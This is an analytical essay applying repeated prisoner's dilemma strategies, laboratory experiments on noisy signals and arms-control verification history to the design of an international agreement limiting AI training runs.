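Under contrite tit-for-tat, each state is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. A state loses good standing by cheating without justification and regains it by complying while its rival punishes it. Cheating is justified only when the cheater is in good standing and its rival is not, so a state in good standing can punish an offender by cheating in return without losing its own standing.

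| Standing last quarter | What the state does now | Effect on its own standing |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Complies | Cheating would lose it |
| Own good, rival's bad | Exceeds the limit as punishment | Stays good either way |
| Own bad, rival's good | Complies and accepts punishment | Complying restores it |
| Both bad | Complies | Complying restores it |

Suppose a company in State A starts a forbidden training run without its government's permission, and both governments learn of it.

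| Quarter | A | B | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exceeds the limit by accident | complies | A bad, B good |
| 2 | complies | exceeds the limit | both good |
| 3 | complies | complies | both good |

Under strict tit-for-tat, A would retaliate in quarter 3 for B's breach in quarter 2, but under the contrite rule it does not, because that breach was justified. Each state gets 5 in one quarter and 0 in the other, so each loses 1 in total because of the error. Unless something else goes wrong, there is only one retaliation, compared with an average of two when both states forgive a third of breaches.

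Both states have selfish reasons to follow the rule. B gets 5 by punishing A but would get only 3 by ignoring the breach. A could refuse its punishment and exceed the limit again in quarter 2, which would give it 1 instead of 0. But it would still be in bad standing and would have to accept 0 in quarter 3 instead of 3. Accepting the punishment at once is better for any government with a δ above 1/3. A deliberate breach gains a state 2 but loses it 3 a quarter later, so the state ends up worse off if its δ is above 2/3.

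Boerlijst and colleagues credit the strategy to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden showed that when players occasionally make mistakes in carrying out their moves, a player facing a contrite opponent does worse by departing from the strategy than by following it. The strategy is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other strategy can spread in a population that already uses it. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that both a modified tit-for-tat and unconditional defection have this property. Two states already in an AI race would therefore not necessarily become contrite on their own, and might first have to negotiate an agreement.

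### Contrition compared with generosity

Unlike generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat is as good as strict tit-for-tat at establishing itself among defectors. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with only defectors and received random new strategies over time, with a 0.1% chance of error in each move. Contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it prevailed in 79 of 100 runs at T = 5.5 and 71 of 100 at T = 3.5. At T = 5, the value used here, it was again the most common outcome.

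*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two remedies using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which successful strategies become more common. The paper found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise. Against players that have adapted, contrite tit-for-tat is even better, because it restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

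The table, calculated with the payoffs used here, helps explain why the opponents matter. In the calculation, each state accidentally makes the wrong move 2% of the time, both sides see every move correctly, and generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of breaches. Each entry is the long-run average payoff to the state using the rule on the left.

| | Against strict | Against generous | Against contrite |
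|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.94 | 2.56 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.92 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.53 | 2.94 | 2.96 |

Strict tit-for-tat makes no allowance for accidents. When a contrite state accidentally breaches an agreement with a rival that plays strict tit-for-tat, it accepts one retaliation and the matter ends. But when the rival breaches by accident, the contrite state punishes it, and the rival strikes back even though the punishment was deserved. The contrite state treats that as a new offence, and the cycle continues until another accident breaks it. A generous state would eventually end the cycle by letting a breach pass.

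Generosity is less useful against a contrite rival. The rival makes amends for its own accidents, so the generous state does not need to forgive them. The generous state's own accidents take longer to repair, because two times in three it responds to deserved retaliation by retaliating again.

The entries in Axelrod's second tournament had not adapted to noise either. When Knight and colleagues added noise, tit-for-tat fell from first place to 28th of 63. Unlike Axelrod's contestants, two governments negotiating an AI agreement can agree in advance on how to handle accidents. This is an argument for contrition, provided both sides adopt it.

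Contrition also avoids the trade-off between forgiveness and exploitation, which *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes too. A contrite state punishes every unjustified breach it sees, so with perfect monitoring, a rival that cheated every other quarter would average only 2.5 against it.

However, Wu and Axelrod studied noise in the form of random errors in carrying out a choice. Their result supports contrition as a remedy for unauthorised training runs, but it is no evidence that contrition would help a state whose rival has misread an electricity bill.

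### When the breach never happened

Suppose an informant tells B's intelligence service that a laboratory in A has begun a forbidden run. The informant actually saw the laboratory repeating old safety tests. B believes the report but keeps it secret to protect the source. Both states use contrite tit-for-tat, and each keeps its own record of who is in good standing.

| Quarter | A | B | A's record afterwards | B's record afterwards |
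|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | complies | both good | A bad |
| 2 | complies | exceeds the limit | B bad | both good |
| 3 | exceeds the limit | complies | both good | A bad |
| 4 | complies | exceeds the limit | B bad | both good |

In quarter 2, B punishes A for what it thinks was a breach and considers the matter settled. A doesn't know that B considers it guilty, so it sees B's move as an unprovoked breach and punishes B in quarter 3, thinking this is justified. B then sees A as breaching again immediately after being punished. Boerlijst and colleagues trace the same sequence and find that after a single misperception the average payoff drops to (T + S)/2, which is 2.5 here.

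Contrition never starts because each state always considers itself in good standing. By its own record, it exceeds the limit only when the other is in bad standing. The rule therefore requires it to exceed the limit whenever it last saw its rival do so, which is strict tit-for-tat. If misperceptions are the only errors, contrite and strict tit-for-tat produce the same moves, so all the earlier results for strict tit-for-tat apply.

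Other rules based on standing can do worse. Under Remorse, a strategy described by Boerlijst and colleagues, a player cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both sides cooperated last time. Remorse also recovers from implementation errors, but after one misperception its average payoff is 1.75, because the players spend half their time in mutual defection. The same researchers designed Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift that replaces standing with a simpler internal variable and withstands both kinds of error. Such a rule might suit states that cannot share evidence, though ministers might find it harder to defend than a rule based on fault.

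B could announce why it is exceeding the limit. A knows it is innocent, so it would learn that B had made a mistake, and its best response would be to keep complying. Compared with retaliating, this would give A 3 instead of 5 in quarter 3, but 3 instead of 0 in quarter 4. However, if A always tolerated breaches that B described as punishment, B could invent an offence whenever it wanted to exceed the limit.

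### One record for both sides

A finding that both sides accept can make the private signal public. Suppose B retaliates in quarter 2, as before, but then takes its accusation to a body whose findings both states have agreed to accept. The body reports at the end of the quarter, before A acts on its own grievance.

The cycle ends whether the body clears A or wrongly finds it guilty, though it ends one quarter sooner after the wrong finding. If the body clears A, B's breach in quarter 2 was unjustified, so B is in bad standing. B complies in quarter 3 while A exceeds the limit in return, and both comply from quarter 4. If the body wrongly finds A guilty, B's breach was justified and A has already complied while B punished it, so both are in good standing and comply from quarter 3.

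To stop the retaliation, the two sides need to agree on a finding more than they need it to be correct. A late finding can still help, because each state's standing depends only on the previous quarter's standings and moves, and the parties can recalculate every standing from the disputed quarter onward. Even after two years of alternating retaliation, at most one more punishment is due.

Sharing a record can bring a large gain even if the monitors get no better. With the precise monitor (80% detection, 5% false alarms), two states that rely on private reports average 2.76 under either strict or contrite tit-for-tat. If both governments instead receive the same reports, and an alarm puts the state it names in bad standing, the average rises to 2.95. Mistaken punishments still occur, but each leads to a single quarter of retaliation unless there is another false alarm.

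A shared record also removes the perverse effect of better detection. With private reports, raising detection to 98% lowered the average payoff to 1.78. When the record is shared, a state has no reason to answer a justified retaliation, even one it detects clearly. The average payoff stays at 2.95, and a real cheater is more likely to get caught.

Deterrence still requires accurate findings. After each finding, the accused state receives 0 instead of 3 in the next quarter. At δ = 0.95, that loss is worth 2.85 now, slightly more than the payment of 2.67 that deterred cheating with the precise monitor. The poor monitor required a payment of 6.67, so a state would have to accept punishment for about three quarters after each finding. An innocent government would find that much harder to accept, and with this monitor it would face a false finding about once every five quarters.

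An innocent state might reject a finding against it even when accepting would serve it better. Accepting would mean admitting, at least formally, to something it had not done, and other governments might remember the admission longer than the circumstances. The agreement could make acceptance easier by separating it from admission. A state would agree in advance to act as if it were in bad standing after a finding against it, but could still deny the breach in public. The rule would still work as long as the state did not retaliate.

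### An unauthorised run that a government admits

When a breach is real, the side that committed it can provide the shared record by admitting it. Suppose a company in A uses 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model, three times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A's government finds the run in the company's logs and reports it to B. Both sides now know that A is in bad standing. B responds for one quarter while A complies, and the agreement continues.

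Nobody has to establish whether A's government approved the run. Standing depends on what happened and on whether the state had cause, so A has the same obligations whether the company deceived its regulators or the regulators deliberately ignored the run. This avoids disputes like the one in September 2026 over what the Chinese government knew about six of its firms. It also gives governments a reason to supervise their companies closely, because the state is held responsible for a company's breach.

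In the model, B's compensation is to exceed the limit for a quarter. If larger systems endanger everyone, the states may prefer another form of compensation. A could leave part of its permitted computing power idle for a quarter, or let B use it for permitted work. A would also have to make the company delete the AI model under inspection. Otherwise A would keep a permanent advantage in return for one quarter of contrition.

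### Why a government might stay silent

The rule depends on both sides seeing every real breach. If A's government discovers the run before B does, it can choose whether to report it. If it admits the breach, it loses 3 for certain. If it stays silent, it loses 3 only if B's monitors detect the run, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 with the precise monitor and 1.5 with the poor one. A government that wants only to minimise its losses will therefore say nothing in either case.

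There are other reasons for silence. An admission reveals to the rival what the company was able to build, and it gives the government's domestic opponents evidence of poor supervision. It may also make later alarms more dangerous, because B would already think A more likely to cheat. B might also suspect that A admitted a small breach to distract from a larger one.

The parties could make honesty pay by setting a lower penalty for breaches that a state reports itself. Let F be the penalty after a finding and *c* the penalty after an admission. Ignoring discounting, a state that has discovered a breach does better to admit it if

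*c* < *d* × F.

But *c* can't be too low, or a government could cheat deliberately, confess and keep most of the gain. A compliant state expects to lose *a* × F to false alarms, while one that cheats and confesses gains 2 and pays *c*. To deter this,

*c* > 2 + *a* × F.

With the precise monitor and F = 3, *c* must be between 2.15 and 2.4. Negotiators could hardly set a penalty that exactly, since nobody can measure the gain from a training run to within a tenth. Raising F to 5 widens the range to 2.25–4. With the poor monitor, no value of *c* works unless F is above 6.67. Reducing what a state can keep from a breach helps more than raising F. If inspectors could confirm that the company had deleted the model and that nobody had benefited from it, the 2 would disappear from the second condition. With the precise monitor and F = 3, any *c* above 0.15 would then be enough, and governments could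 admit accidents and face only a small penalty.

### False contrition

A state could also breach the agreement on purpose, call it an accident and accept its punishment. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a strategy of this sort, Remorseful Prober, in 1989. Boerlijst and colleagues summarise it as defecting once in a while and then accepting retaliation without complaint.

In the basic game such a state would gain nothing by pretending. The contrite rule punishes accidental and deliberate breaches alike, so the state gains 2 from each detected probe and loses 3. False contrition becomes attractive when the other side reduces the penalty for accidents, when monitors miss many of the probes, or when the gain from a breach lasts longer than the punishment. For AI the lasting gain may be the most serious problem, because a company's engineers will remember which training methods worked even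 after inspectors have watched the company delete the model's weights.

Because a single accident is weak evidence about intent, the parties might count how many each state admits. If honest accidents happen in 2% of quarters, a state has about a 5% chance of three or more in ten years. An agreement could treat the first two admissions leniently and apply the full penalty to the third. That would sometimes punish an unlucky government too harshly, and a cheater could still rely on lenient treatment for two breaches. The parties could make this harder to exploit by requiring every admission to include the company's logs, so that inspectors could check whether officials had ordered the run. Confessing would then be riskier for a government that had ordered it than for one that had been careless.

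## How people behave when signals are noisy

Theorists designed most of the rules compared so far, and computer simulations selected the rest. Experimenters have also paid people to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors built in, leaving them to choose their own strategies. When cooperation was profitable enough, most subjects let at least one apparent defection go unpunished, and they usually earned more by doing so. When signals became much less accurate, however, subjects punished too little to deter cheating.

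### Slow to anger

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated game in anonymous pairs at a Harvard laboratory. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average, and players then changed partners. In the main treatments a computer introduced implementation errors by reversing each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when an error had changed their own move, but not when one had changed their partner's.

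A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. When the partner received 5, each player earned 3 if both cooperated, and a player who defected alone earned 5, as in the AI example. Unlike in that example, each player earned 0 if both defected, and a player who cooperated alone lost 2.

Experimenters distinguish leniency, which is not punishing a first apparent defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after punishing. The measure of leniency here is the share of players who kept cooperating right after the first defection in a game. The measure of forgiveness is how often players who had begun by cooperating, but were now defecting against a partner who had defected, went back to cooperating.

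| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

With a benefit of 3 and this much noise, no threat can make cooperation worthwhile, and subjects were much quicker to punish. The article gives two different figures for leniency at the lowest benefit.

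A simple calculation shows why leniency can make sense. Suppose three-quarters of partners always intend to cooperate and the rest always intend to defect. With an error rate of 1/8, a defector is seven times as likely as a cooperator to be seen defecting. If a partner defects in the first round, the odds that it was an error are 3 to 7, or a 30% chance. If the partner cooperated in the first round and defected in the second, the two observations cancel out and the chance of an error is 75%. Another defection in the third round lowers it to 30%. Many subjects described something similar in a questionnaire, saying they put the first defection down to error and began defecting only after two or three.

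### Which strategies people used, and what they earned

A strategy is hard to identify from a few moves. A player who keeps cooperating after a partner defects once is not using strict tit-for-tat, but might be planning to cooperate whatever happens or waiting for a second defection before retaliating. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore listed 20 candidate strategies and assumed that each subject used one of them throughout the last four games, with occasional slips. They calculated how probable each subject's choices would be under each strategy, then found the mix of strategies that made all the choices together most probable. The method recovered the right mix from simulated players, though it can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of people use. Subjects departed from their supposed strategies in an estimated 9–12% of choices.

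When the benefit was 4 or more, about 60% of subjects used lenient strategies. Some played tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after their partner defected twice in a row. Others played a lenient grim trigger, defecting permanently after two or three consecutive bad rounds. Only 6–9% played strict tit-for-tat, and 14–23% always defected.

The researchers then simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix that subjects actually used. These are some of the results, in points per game with 1/8 errors:

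| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When the benefit was 4 or more, lenient strategies earned the most among the strategies people used. But strict tit-for-tat came within about 2% of tit-for-two-tats, probably because an eight-round game ends before alternating retaliation can do much damage. The table is stronger evidence against grim trigger, which cost its users almost a fifth of their earnings at the highest benefit.

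The lenient players were also lucky that their opponents didn't try harder to exploit them. A player who defected in the first round and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any cooperative strategy, by 0.9% at a benefit of 5 and 0.2% at 8, but the analysis found no sign that anyone did so. Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating triggers retaliation only when an error produces two defections in a row, and the same weakness limits generous tit-for-tat. Students playing for a few dollars didn't look hard for this weakness, but a government planning to cheat on a treaty probably would.

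Always defecting remained common even where it earned much less. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these subjects never learned that cooperating could earn them more. With a benefit of 8, 16% of subjects defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to see how partners would treat a cooperator. Similarly, a government that is sure its rival will cheat could fail to discover that it is wrong because it rarely cooperates.

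No subject appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even at the highest benefit, where it is an equilibrium and evolutionary models predict that people will adopt it. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski reached a different conclusion in 1996, after comparing it with generous tit-for-tat in an experiment without noise. Their subjects rarely cooperated after successfully exploiting a partner, which Wedekind and Milinski took as evidence of win-stay, lose-shift. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the same subjects rarely cooperated after both players had defected, when win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates, and think some form of grim trigger fits the data better. People may find it strange to respond to mutual defection by trusting the other side.

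Leniency doesn't seem to have come from kindness. At the end of each session, subjects could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to be lenient.

A later team repeated the experiment at the California Institute of Technology and got nearly the same results. But at the University of Nottingham, only 47% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the benefit was 4, compared with 75% at Harvard. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, who ran the Nottingham sessions for *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), suspect that the gap comes from differences in the participants or in the lengths of the games. If two groups of students can differ this much under the same rules, the Harvard percentages are a poor guide to how often any particular government would be lenient.

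### When each side sees a different signal

In the Harvard experiment, both players saw the same moves. Private signals should make cooperation harder, because neither player knows what the other has seen. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2015), with 206 subjects at New York University. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9.

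One group saw their partners' actual moves. For everyone else, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. In the public version, both players saw both signals, while in the private version, each saw only the signal about the other's move. Average payoffs were the same throughout: 42.2 each for mutual cooperation, 50.2 for defecting alone, 19.8 each for mutual defection and 11.8 for cooperating alone. The table gives results for the last four games, with strategy shares estimated as in the Harvard study.

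| | Actual moves | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Subjects cooperated as often with private signals as when they saw every move correctly. In the first round, they cooperated significantly less with private signals than with public ones. Over all rounds they also cooperated less, by 12 percentage points, but this gap was not statistically significant. With only four sessions per version, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Public noise does not always increase cooperation. Cooperation rose from 46% to 58% with public noise in this experiment, but in an earlier one by Aoyagi and Fréchette it fell steadily as a public signal became noisier.

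People changed most in how they decided to punish. With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy, used by about 20% of subjects, was a running tally. It starts at zero, adds a point for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the tally is negative. A new partner can therefore lose cooperation after one bad signal, but a partner with a good recent record loses it only after three in a row. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage done by noise.

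This is much more encouraging than the model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in which one private misreading can trap two peaceful states in conflict. But after every game, the experimenters showed both players the full history of moves and signals. Subjects could see how often an apparent defection had been a misreading and use that knowledge with their next partner, whereas two intelligence services never compare their files this way.

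Companies with more at stake have also been unwilling to rely on private signals. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members worked hard to share their sales figures with one another. They also transferred profits through sales between firms, much as in the compensation scheme described earlier.

### Too little punishment when signals are poor

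A 10% error rate may be optimistic for AI monitoring. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, compared signals that were right 90% of the time with signals that were right 70% of the time. They assigned 112 students in Tokyo to each. Signals were private, and games continued after each round with probability 29/30, so a typical game was much longer than in the American experiments. Each player earned 60 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 70 and the cooperator 5. Defecting therefore gained a player 10 points and took 55 from the partner.

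These numbers determine how strongly people need to retaliate. Suppose a player defects once against a partner who responds only to the latest signal. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal by 80 percentage points with the accurate monitor (from 10% to 90%) and by 40 points with the poor one (from 30% to 70%). Let *w* be the amount by which a bad signal lowers the partner's probability of cooperating next time. Defecting doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least 10:

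(29/30) × 0.8 × *w* × 55 ≥ 10 with the accurate monitor, which requires *w* ≥ 0.235,

(29/30) × 0.4 × *w* × 55 ≥ 10 with the poor monitor, which requires *w* ≥ 0.47.

Retaliation has to be twice as strong with the poor monitor because cheating changes the signal half as much. Yet it was slightly weaker:

| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
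| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Strength of retaliation (*w*) | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Strength needed to deter | 0.235 | 0.47 |
| Expected loss from defecting once to gain 10 | 15.5 | 6.1 |

With accurate signals, people punished somewhat more than was necessary. With poor signals, they punished so little that cheating paid. (If each subject counts equally, however many good or bad signals that subject saw, *w* is 0.297 and 0.247, and the conclusions are the same.)

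The poor monitor mainly made people trust good signals less. Cooperation fell by 20 points after a good signal and by 12 after a bad one. Both reactions are understandable, since each kind of signal is less reliable, but together they make a partner's response depend less on how a player behaves. A government with poor intelligence might make the same mistake, withholding cooperation from a rival that appears to comply and overlooking many apparent breaches. The rival would then have little reason to comply.

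Another remedy for poor signals is to gather more of them before acting, but most subjects didn't do this either. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 37.5% of subjects used strategies that looked back more than one round when signals were accurate, and 21% did when signals were poor. Agreements may need to require longer reviews, because people don't seem to adopt them unprompted when they need them most.

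Most of these subjects, 53% with accurate signals and 59% with poor ones, seemed to use some form of generous tit-for-tat. In the Harvard study, by contrast, most leniency came from waiting for another defection before retaliating, and this held even after the researchers added random strategies to their list. The games differed in length, payoffs and who saw the signals, so Kayaba and colleagues can't say which difference was responsible. The statistics also can't show whether a subject randomised on purpose or was merely inconsistent.

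### Messages that may be false

In all these experiments, players who defected by accident had no way to explain themselves, but Arechar and colleagues gave them one. They had 312 people in Nottingham play the Harvard game with a 1/8 error rate and benefits of 3 or 4. In half the sessions, each player had to send one of two messages with every move, stating which action they had chosen. The message always arrived correctly, but the sender could lie.

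In standard theory, free messages create no new equilibrium in simple public strategies in this game. In the laboratory, their effect on cooperation depended on the payoffs. With a benefit of 4, cooperation rose from 47% to 60% in the first round and from 33% to 44% over all rounds. With a benefit of 3, first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, which was only marginally significant, and overall cooperation fell from 25% to 21%, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that when cooperation does not pay, a claim of good intentions is not credible and may make partners more suspicious.

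Most messages were true, 78% with the higher benefit and 68% with the lower. But in almost every lie, a player who had meant to defect claimed to have meant to cooperate. Players who had meant to cooperate sent the same message, so it was weak evidence. Only 24% of the defections that came with this claim were accidents when the benefit was higher, and only 8% when it was lower.

Even so, the claim was some evidence of an accident. With the higher benefit, players meant to cooperate in about 44% of rounds, so about 10% of the defections their partners saw were accidents. Among defections followed by an excuse, the share was 24%, partly because about 60% of deliberate defectors admitted what they had done.

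Partners responded sensibly to excuses. The table shows the share who cooperated after seeing a defection, grouped by what happened in the round before the defection.

| What the partner did | Benefit 4 | Benefit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected with an excuse | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected with an excuse twice in a row | 16% | 7% |

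In the first two rows, the partner had also claimed to cooperate in the earlier round. With the higher benefit, an excuse after a clean round raised the chance of leniency by 23 percentage points, but a repeated excuse helped little. A government that blames a company for an unauthorised training run could similarly expect some benefit of the doubt the first time, if the agreement is worth keeping, and much less the second time.

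Evidence of intent works better than a statement of intent. In another experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, errors still changed players' moves, but players could see what their partners had intended. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, players then mostly ignored the errors. A diplomatic message sent with a company's logs would fall somewhere between the two experiments, depending on how easily the sender could have altered the logs.

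### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. At Harvard, cooperating with a partner who was really defecting cost 2 points, or about seven cents, and subjects took an average of 1.3 seconds to decide. People might be less lenient if a mistake could endanger their country, but they might also be more careful about starting a fight. The experiments do not test either possibility.

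Subjects also knew far more about the game than a government would. The instructions gave them the exact error rate, every error was independent of the others, and nobody could increase the number of false alarms to hide a violation. A subject who saw a defection could reasonably attribute it to error, knowing that the error rate was one in eight. An intelligence agency that doesn't know how often its own methods fail would lack that basis for judging an apparent violation.

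Most games ended within a few minutes, and players then started again with someone new. Grudges could not build up over years, but players had little time to earn trust. Each subject also decided alone, without the domestic pressure that Downs describes. If that pressure is strong, governments would be less lenient than students even when their leaders reason the same way.

The largest difference between these games and advanced AI is that no player in the games could gain a decisive advantage. Each round offered the same payoffs regardless of earlier play, so a defector could gain a few points but could not use them to make later retaliation ineffective. A player could therefore wait for a second defection and still punish it fully in the next round, but a state that waited for a second alarm might find that its rival had used the time to build a system that neither sanctions nor a renewed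 race could counter.

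## False alarms in the history of arms control

Since the early 1960s, governments have had to interpret ambiguous signals under arms control agreements, with far higher stakes than in laboratory experiments. Some false alarms ended within months, but one lasted more than a decade and another helped start a war. Governments have also missed real violations, or taken years to respond to ones they detected.

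### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some unexplained events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and every visit was also an opportunity for espionage.

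A rough calculation suggests that the number of unexplained events mattered at least as much as the number of visits. Suppose seismologists cannot explain 100 events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Inspectors would find at least one test 14% of the time with three visits and 31% of the time with seven. If better seismology cut the list to 20 events, still including the five tests, they would find one 60% of the time with three visits.

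The treaty the two countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Neither side had accused the other of cheating, but the prospect of alarms that nobody could resolve helped keep underground tests out. Both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

### A bias that looked like cheating

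In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries began observing it in 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Almost at once, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount that the Carter administration protested privately and that the Soviet government firmly rejected the charge.

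Analysts estimated each yield from the strength of the P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive. They used a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction,

and took A and B from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock beneath the Soviet sites transmits it well. Evernden and Marsh (1987) likewise attribute the difference to geology. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an identical one in Nevada. American scientists had already seen this effect on their own territory. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

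In 1977 the monitoring centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so suppose for illustration that the uncorrected formula overestimated every Soviet explosion by a factor of 2.25. Magnitude is logarithmic, so half the correction would remove a factor of √2.25, or 1.5, and leave another factor of 1.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then read as 225 kilotons on average.

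Each reading also contains random error. US officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If all of that error is random, averaging *n* tests reduces the factor from 2 to 2^(1/√*n*).

| Tests of exactly 150 kilotons | 95% range of the average, random error only | 95% range with the remaining bias |
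|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75–300 | 113–450 |
| 4 | 106–212 | 159–318 |
| 16 | 126–178 | 189–268 |
| 100 | 140–161 | 210–241 |

More readings reduce the random error but not the bias, which pushes every reading in the same direction. After one test, an analyst cannot tell whether a reading of 225 means cheating or chance. After four, the whole range lies above the legal limit, and each further test makes the analyst more confident that a violation occurred, although none did.

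To remove a bias, analysts had to calibrate their estimates by recording explosions whose yield they knew. With the same random error, they could use five such explosions to measure the bias to within a factor of about 1.36. The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of such data, but only after both sides had ratified the treaty. Some senators were unwilling to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

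The panel chose the small correction because it wanted to be relatively sure of not underestimating the yields of Soviet tests. That preference is defensible if missing a violation is worse than making a false accusation, but it belonged in the decision about when to accuse. Because the panel built it into the yield estimates, officials could mistake deliberately cautious figures for neutral measurements. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

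The Heritage Foundation, one of the accusers, complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction instead of challenging Moscow, and so had made tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. Without calibration data, it was hard to prove to skeptics that the correction was sound.

With the best estimate of the bias, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. All of them are within the scatter that random error would produce. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

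Defense Department witnesses also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. Random error doesn't help a cheater much, because a 200-kiloton test could just as easily be measured at 250. A known bias in the cheater's favour would help much more. If the formula understated every yield by a third, a state could test at 225 kilotons and appear to be exactly at the 150-kiloton limit.

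The dispute didn't lead either country to abandon the limit, but it took up years of negotiation over verification. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, so this part of their account is less neutral than the seismology. The delay did little to improve measurement. In a joint experiment in 1988, the on-site method that Washington preferred gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140.

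The US government said that test complied with the treaty, and even a small excess would not necessarily have caused a crisis. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Negotiators called this the "whoops" clause. It covered accidental breaches, but it did not address the misperception that made dozens of legal tests look too large.

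### Alarms that investigators settled

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, less than a year earlier. US intelligence had also seen activity at the site, and some officials suspected a secret test. The US government asked Russia for an explanation, and Russia said the event was an earthquake. Seismologists outside government used records from several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and found a smaller shock a few hours later. In early November the CIA, after consulting an outside panel, announced that the event had not been nuclear.

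The activity at the site made the alarm seem more credible, but it had nothing to do with the seismic event. Independent scientists could discover this without visiting Russia because they had the same seismic records as the government and could locate the source themselves.

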